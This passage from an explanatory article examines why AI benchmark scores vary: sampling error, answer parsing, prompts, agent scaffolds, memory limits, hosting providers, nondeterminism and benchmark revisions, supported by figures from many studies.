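A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3.0 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of √(3.0² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points. A six-point gap is only 1.4 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 16% of the time. The gap would have to be more than 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

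This calculation makes chance look slightly too plausible, because both scores come from the same 198 questions. It is better to count the questions whose result changed. Six points is about 12 questions. If only 12 changed, all from wrong to right, chance would be a very poor explanation. But if 40 changed, 26 for the better and 14 for the worse, the net gain of 12 would be 12/√40, or 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Epoch AI's article doesn't give this count, but scores varied by a similar amount under identical settings, which suggests chance. Also, 74% and 80% were the lowest and highest of several results, and these tend to be further apart than two results chosen in advance.

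Repeating the test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which questions happen to be on it. Halving that error takes four times as many questions.

A small test can mislead people about how much a prompt matters. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three different prompts. On a 77-question test, one small model scored 53.2% with a plain prompt and 70.1% when told to reply with only a letter. The statistical test across the three prompts gave a p-value of 0.01, but with eight models there is about an 8% chance that at least one will produce a result that extreme by luck. The 17-point difference disappeared on 1,037 other LSAT questions, where the same model scored 63.2% with the plain prompt and 62.7% with the letter-only prompt.

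Epoch AI also compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI got 84.5%. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch AI's run. None of the eight differences was significant.

This is good evidence that developers weren't exaggerating their scores by much, though the standard errors, at 2 to 3.2 points, are too large to rule out a small exaggeration. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven were 1.1 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on a 198-question test.

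GPQA-Diamond is now less useful for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, removed it from its main index on 4 September because models had saturated it. At a score of 95%, the standard error is 1.5 points, or three questions, so the difference between models at 94% and 96% could be due to chance.

### Reading the answer

A harness can score a written answer by searching the model's reply for something like "Answer: B". It can also score by probability, counting the option the model rates most probable as its choice, which requires no written reply.

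These methods can score the same question differently. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives B a higher probability than A, C or D, but its most probable token is the word "Zygote". The model earns a point if the software compares only the four letters, but not if it checks the text the model writes.

A dispute in 2023 showed how much this could matter. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes what happened when the company, which ran the leaderboard, put the same models through three harnesses:

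| Model | Probability of each letter | Written letter | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

The last column shows scores from the method the leaderboard used, which put Falcon first instead of third. The prompts differed slightly too, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI later changed its harness, which had produced the low scores, to match the original MMLU code.

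A similar disagreement arose over Google's Gemini. Google's paper reported a score of 71.8% on MMLU, but outside researchers got 65.22%, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). Many developers' papers described their prompts in too little detail for others to recreate them.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) still found this problem when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by written answer and 86.6% by probability, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. The scoring method therefore determines which of the two models scores higher, and no fixed correction could work for both. These were extreme cases, however. Among the eight models where the method made a difference, the median change was 2.8 points.

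Limits on the length of a reply can distort a score even more. The SecEval benchmark allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the harness searched the error messages for answers. A few happened to contain the right letter, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Some harnesses leave unreadable answers out of the total, which can make a score far too high. On another test, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so it scored 100% under the benchmark's rule. It would have scored 0.2% if all 1,000 questions had been counted.

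Anyone who looked at the replies would notice failures this large, but smaller ones are easier to miss. *D-COT*, a 2026 paper on training small models, reports that the harness could not find an answer in 30.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies on GPQA-Diamond.

Qwen3-8B's raw score was 43.0%. Scoring the unreadable replies at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, raises it to 50.8%. That figure is still too low if many of those replies contained the right answer in an unexpected form.

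Some of what people call prompt sensitivity comes from the test software failing to read a model's answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt formats on four models and seven tasks, with a total of 140,000 replies. Whether the software could read the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between formats.

### Can the harness change which model wins?

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested this with three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), hate speech (ToxiGen) and needless refusals (XSTest). They varied four things:

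- the prompt, with four versions;
- the number of worked examples (none, three or five);
- the temperature (0, 0.3 or 0.7);
- the scoring method (written answer or probability).

Temperature doesn't apply to probability scoring, so four of the benchmarks each have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 settings for written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 for probabilities, or 48 in total. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, works only with probabilities and has 12. With three models, that makes 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations.

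For each pair of models, A and B, Li and colleagues calculated a flip rate:

min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

N₊ is the number of settings in which A scores higher, N₋ is the number in which B does, and |C| is the total number of settings, including ties. If A wins in 30 settings, B wins in 16, and they tie in 2, the flip rate is 16/48, or 0.33, because B scores higher in a third of the settings even though A wins more often. A rate of 0 means the lead never reverses, and 0.5, the maximum, means each model wins half the time.

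The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | All settings | Written answers only | Orderings of the three models, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (23 of 48) | 0.361 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 (21 of 48) | 0.250 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 0.361 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 (14 of 48) | 0.361 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3 of 12) | – | 3 |

On XSTest, choosing the right settings can produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models, though one ranking appears only at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, some of the reversals come from switching between scoring methods that measure different things. The 12 probability settings all gave the same ranking, but models still swapped places between settings that used written answers.

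The flip rate counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of fifty. Each benchmark had about 295 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and some of the reversals may be between models that are practically tied. Li and colleagues partly checked for this by rerunning four of the TruthfulQA settings on three random selections, each containing 80% of the questions. No lead reversed, although two models tied once. But the selections shared most of their questions, so this isn't a strong test.

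Their own harness also had bugs. An early version cut off the end of long prompts, so when worked examples filled the available space, the model never received the question. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed some scores by as much as 51 points.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used harnesses with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% with EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% with Stanford's HELM and 67.7% with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. Only HELM and Inspect included BBQ, on which the model scored 91.0% and 68.3% respectively, a gap of 22.7 points.

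The harnesses were partly measuring different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect's compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each harness also drew its own 300 questions, so the questions may have differed. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) found different questions in two runs of one HELM test, so even a shared recipe doesn't guarantee the same questions. The experiment therefore shows that a benchmark's name and a list of settings aren't enough to reproduce a score, but it can't show how much each difference contributed.

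Li and colleagues ran the three small models in the main study in a compressed form that fits on a consumer graphics card. They chose the settings by hand, so the flip rates don't measure how often published rankings are wrong. They also tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, in four settings. The spread of scores almost vanished on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, but on TruthfulQA and BBQ it was as large as before or slightly larger.

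### Have prompt effects shrunk?

Score differences between prompts have shrunk a lot for models that reason before answering. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model without built-in reasoning, in which scores with the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. In Ku's tests on 1,037 LSAT questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Ku's statistical tests showed that any differences between prompts were smaller than 2 points for both models.

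The scores of models that get almost everything right have little room to vary, so these two results could be misleading. But Ku also tested two small reasoning models that scored around 60%, and their averages changed by no more than 1.5 points.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests, including GPQA, without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points the most harmful change of each type cost, averaged over the six tests:

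| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures are for the worst version of each change, and Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the loss is due to chance. Adding typos also differs from changing the harness, since two harnesses normally contain the same questions without typos. Rewording is a closer comparison, and it barely affected Claude Opus 4.5.

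GPT-5 was more sensitive here than in Ku's study, probably in part because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. But reasoning may not fully remove the problem, since they report that some sensitivity to prompts persists across reasoning settings.

The amount of reasoning a model does also changes its score. *The Metanym Game* (2026) quotes Anthropic's GPQA-Diamond results, in which extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4 from 74.9% to 79.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.0% to 75.4%. When *The Metanym Game* repeated the test with thinking off, Opus 4 scored 71.2% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.2%, putting Sonnet 4 ahead. The one-point lead is only about two questions, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is better.

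Reasoning effort still affects the scores of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of mathematical, logical, spatial and visual problems, Astra scored 97.8% at its highest effort and 94.9% at low effort. The gap was wider, at 97.5% against 90.7%, under a stricter rule that requires a right answer on all four attempts.

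## How much do agent software, hardware and hosting change a score?

On tests in which a model writes and runs programs, changing the scaffold has moved scores by between less than 1 point and about 30 points, and giving the test computer more memory has raised them by 6 points. Changing the hosting provider has moved scores by more than 40 points, even on a multiple-choice test. Some of the largest gaps have simple causes, such as a model running out of time or a provider returning an error instead of an answer.

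On Terminal-Bench, the model's commands run on the test computer, and a task often takes twenty or more steps. A missing tool, a slow reply or a crash at any step can make the model fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* therefore describes such benchmarks as tests of a whole system, in which any component can affect the score. A multiple-choice question, by contrast, needs only one reply, and extra memory in the computer that runs the harness won't improve it.

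### Changing the scaffold

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* treats these figures as percentage points and describes Epoch AI's chart, in which three scaffolds gave scores from about 55% to 72%.

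Scores for older models could differ by more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek itself reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Two organisations ran those tests, so other settings may have differed too. Brand and Denain also saw that some models often failed to call the scaffold's tools correctly, which directly lowered their scores because those attempts counted as failures.

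Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They put each model through all 500 tasks ten times with each of two scaffolds. These are the average scores for two of the models at their recommended temperatures:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with the nano-agent scaffold and by half a point with R2E-Gym. Chance can't explain this difference, because scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 1 to 1.5 points. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, and no model had trained with it. DeepSWE-preview had been trained with R2E-Gym, which may be why it did slightly better there. Adding a fixed number of points couldn't correct for the change of scaffold,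 because switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's score by 29 points and raised DeepSWE-preview's by 3.

A change of scaffold can also reverse the order of two leading companies' models. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes tests on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.) It ran every model with Terminus 2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and then repeated the OpenAI models with Codex:

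| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

With the Terminus 2 scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3. The standard error of each gap is about 2.6 points, so GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance, but the 10.5-point swing between the two comparisons is too large for that. The smaller OpenAI models gained most from Codex. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 with Codex, the model scored 3 points below OpenAI's figure, so knowing which scaffold OpenAI used wasn't enough to reproduce its score exactly.

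According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026 and reran key models. Scores rose significantly, but because all three changed at once, the rerun can't show how much the scaffold contributed. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the older results. The new scaffold has a command line and two sets of file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose these tool styles partly because other developers often adopt them. A standard scaffold still has to use some format, and it will favor models that have learned that format.

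### Do scaffolds still matter for the newest models?

The effect is often smaller for the newest models, partly because their scores are so high. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, so a better one could have added at most 3 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models on 642 repaired tasks, using three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

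| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Two of the models' scores hardly changed, but those of Inkling, the weakest, had a range of 7.5 points. Dan and colleagues calculate that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. That doesn't make the effect negligible, because the figure is for single attempts, whose outcomes depend mostly on the task and on luck. Even the choice of model, which clearly matters, explained only 2.7% by the same measure.

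GPT-6 Astra got almost the same score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two different scaffolds. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8, with Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.27% with Terminus 2. These are separate leaderboards, so differences in other settings could have cancelled out the scaffold's effect. But on ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score moved by 37 points when the software around it changed. A strong model may do well with a plain scaffold on familiar programming work and still depend heavily on its tools elsewhere.

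### Ability or speed?

A scaffold can lower a score just by being slow. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini. An earlier abstract by Buchanan and colleagues names the scaffolds as Codex, which did better, and Terminus 2. When the researchers extended the time limit, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the difference therefore came from how much the model could finish before the limit. At the normal limits, more than half of all failed attempts on the repaired benchmark had run out of time.

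Whether speed should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. Speed matters to someone who needs a server repaired within the hour, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a model can repair it at all. In both cases, two entries need the same time limit to be comparable. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (September 2025) reported that the makers of the agent OB-1 had resubmitted their scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 returned to first place, so the wrong limits hadn't been the only reason for its lead.

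The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models now rarely or never reach it. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

A score also depends on how unfinished work is graded. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever the model had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them. If the harness had failed every unfinished attempt, the model's score would have dropped from 94.9% to about 85%.

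### Anthropic's memory experiment

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount to the container, the sealed-off environment in which the model works. It shut the container down as soon as it used more. The leaderboard ran on another company's system, which let containers go over the limit briefly. A program that needed a little extra memory for an instant could therefore finish on the leaderboard's machines but crash on Anthropic's.

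To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no cap at all. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. It gives these results for three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

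Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points but the change in score was within the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. The extra memory made the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier.

Above 3×, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest came from attempts that would previously have failed without an infrastructure error. With plenty of memory, a model can install large packages, run several heavy programs at once, or use test suites that wouldn't otherwise fit.

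In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, the memory limit can favour one AI model over another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with a generous limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so a tight limit favours them.

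In the terms used for tuning forks, memory below about 3× is an influence quantity, whose effect testers would like to remove. Above that, memory becomes part of what the benchmark measures. The threshold is approximate because Anthropic tried only six settings, and it expects the threshold to differ for other benchmarks. More memory also helped other Anthropic models, by varying amounts, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

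Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it ran 227 problems ten times each and increased the memory up to fivefold. Scores rose at each step, but the total gain was only 1.54 points, and Anthropic gives no p-value for it. A smaller gain is to be expected, since SWE-bench tasks need less memory than Terminal-Bench tasks.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings, because moderate changes in resources moved Terminal-Bench scores by just under 2 points, on top of the usual sampling error of 1 or 2. This rule is sensible for hardware, but gaps above 3 points aren't always reliable either. Scores at the extreme resource settings differed by 6 points, and scaffolds can make a much larger difference.

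The experiment also showed that some resource limits were too low. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), for eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, at least one valid solution could not finish consistently because it had too few resources. In the repaired version, Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed.

Factors other than memory can also affect a score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that in the original SWE-bench, the operating system or Python version could make a correct solution fail a test. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models reply more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this formally.

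### The company that runs the model

Anyone can download an open model's weights, so dozens of providers may offer the same model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each. By The Decoder's reading of the results, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at the best providers and below 40% at the worst.

A provider could score half as much as another while serving an equally good model, because Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a provider refused half the requests, a score of 80% would become 40%. Epoch AI doesn't use this rule for its published scores, where it normally makes sure no errors remain. The experiment measured the scores a tester would get without checking for these errors.

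It found several faults:

- **Rate limits.** Providers restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and refuse the rest. This badly affected GLM-4.6 at several providers.
- **Cut-off answers.** Some replies were empty or stopped early. Some providers had a lower limit on length than they advertised, and others openly set one too low for the test. The model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.
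- **Wrong settings.** A request for high reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon's service correctly through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. Gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

How a tester connects to a provider can affect a score as much as the choice of provider. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% when Epoch AI called the provider Fireworks directly, but Fireworks returned refusals and cut-off replies when called through OpenRouter. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than more established models, which is a problem for testers because new models are the ones people most want scored.

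The clearest evidence that hosting can change a score comes from a fault that was later fixed. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by Artificial Analysis of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at six providers, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's older software had ignored the effort setting and run everything at medium effort. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%.

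CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which Willison thinks helps explain its low score. Its result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of quantization, a milder and common form of compression. In quantization, the provider stores each of the model's weights with fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory and usually runs faster, but every calculation is slightly less exact. Willison found it hard to say how much this reduces accuracy. Epoch AI notes that outsiders can detect quantization only if they have a correct copy of the model to compare against and know the provider's software in detail.

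Even with a sound provider, the interface can lose information. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, designed its M2 model to reason between one tool call and the next, and to reread its earlier reasoning each time. The widely used Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI designed, had no way to send that reasoning back. The model still saw the conversation, but not its own plans. MiniMax reports these scores:

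| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax has a commercial reason to publicise this, since the same article recommends its own service, but the explanation is plausible. MiniMax's version of the OpenAI interface has an extra field for the reasoning, and a tester who sends the contents back avoids the loss, so the gap doesn't depend on whose interface is used. The effect on SWE-bench Verified may be small because a programmer's earlier work remains in the files. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on that benchmark from its newer interface.

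The developer of a closed model often controls the hosting, but testers can still be unsure what they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safety filter passed work to an older model, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was responding.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At a temperature above zero, two replies to the same request usually differ, because the software chooses tokens partly at random. Replies often differ at zero too, although in theory they should be identical.

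Hardware and hosting can change a score because computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but they do billions of additions, spread over many processors. A provider also handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

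The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once the software picks a different token, all later tokens depend on it. In an agent test, one different word can change a command and therefore its output. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

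Over ten runs with identical settings, the gap between the best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores steadier, and Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. It can also lower the average. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A 3-point lead based on one run each is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, even when everything else matches.

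### Attempts, missing tasks and budgets

Extra attempts can raise a score a lot because results vary from one attempt to the next. DeepSWE-preview, with R2E-Gym, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. The stronger Devstral-2, with nano-agent, had a narrower range, solving 76.2% at least once and 49.1% all five times.

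Testers sometimes leave out tasks they can't get to run. OpenAI used 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though it later repaired the others and ran all 500. Epoch AI uses 484.

Suppose a model passes 358 of 477 tasks, or 75.1%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.2% if it passed them all. The possible error is large enough to reverse a close ranking, but the likely error is much smaller, because a task that won't run on one company's computers isn't necessarily a hard one. Epoch AI, which omitted 16 tasks, found that leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that earlier models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

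Token budgets can also affect a score. Epoch AI stops a model after 2 million tokens of new text or 20 million tokens of text it is rereading. It has seen models reach these limits only when something had gone wrong, such as an endless loop. A lower limit would penalise scaffolds that use more tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens for each task it solved with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, although its score with mini-SWE-agent was only 1.5 points higher.

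Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger difference in token use. They ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted. With one of the models, Goose's total works out to fewer than 800 tokens a step, which is very little for software that normally has to resend the whole conversation to the model each time. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes.

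A spending limit avoids that problem, as long as everyone pays the same prices. On a mid-2026 version of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the top entry scored 83.8% and cost $553 to run, while the second scored 83.1% and cost $2,059. With 89 tasks and five attempts at each, the top entry cost about $1.24 an attempt and the second about $4.63. The scores are a statistical tie, but a limit of $2 an attempt would probably have stopped many of the second entry's attempts before they finished.

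## Can a score be carried over to another version or condition?

A score can be converted from one version of a benchmark to another only if the change shifts every model's score by about the same amount. One temperature coefficient corrects the pitch of all tuning forks made of similar steel, but a new set of tasks or a new scaffold often helps one model more than another. When that happens, testers have to run the models again, which they can't do once a developer has withdrawn them.

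### What changes under one name?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest of all in Tier 4. Epoch AI at first estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, after reviewers rechecked a random sample. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Version 2 followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

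| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That is 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The two estimates may count different kinds of error, but such a large gap suggests that the first reviewers missed many errors.

Faulty problems don't lower every model's score equally. If the answer key is wrong, only models that solve the problem correctly lose a mark. Two earlier repairs to Tier 4, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates to January 2026, show this. Epoch AI was then scoring models on 48 private problems, so each problem was worth 2.1 points.

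One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had stored. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort had solved it. The other problem was badly stated, which made the stored answers useless, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Together, the two problems added 4.2 points to GPT-5.2 Pro's score and nothing to the scores of most other models.

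The test conditions also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out, and it reran only some recent, strong models. OpenAI's own early FrontierMath scores came from 180 problems, while Epoch AI was using 290.

Large differences between scores can still be meaningful despite all this. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2 of Tier 4. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19% on version 1, with three problems marked wrong because its requests kept failing. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had been given credit for those three problems and all 19 faulty ones, its score would have been only about 65%. A 5-point lead between the two versions would mean very little.

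Some benchmarks use a second AI model as part of the test. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses one to grade the answers, and tau-bench uses one to play a customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can change scores considerably. If the second model's developer updates or withdraws it, the benchmark changes even though the questions stay the same.

The service behind a model's name can change as well. Epoch AI found that new models often arrive with hosting bugs, which providers fix over time. When it ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, so many requests failed that it had to publish a warning beside the score. A later rerun went smoothly. A score from launch week can therefore understate how well the same model performs a few months later.

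### METR's new task list

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and editing 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. These are the horizons of the seven models that its comparison lists under both versions:

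| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor converts the old column into the new one. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the figures doesn't work well either, missing the later GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 40%. Some of this mismatch is chance, since METR's estimates have wide error margins and the models' answers vary from run to run.

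The revision also made progress look faster. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts that the measurand, the quantity it is estimating, has changed a little.

### When does one offset work?

We can split any score into four parts:

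score = overall average + model effect + condition effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all conditions is above or below the overall average. The condition effect is how much a condition raises or lowers scores on average across all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular condition than the overall average and these two effects predict. For steel tuning forks, the interaction is tiny.

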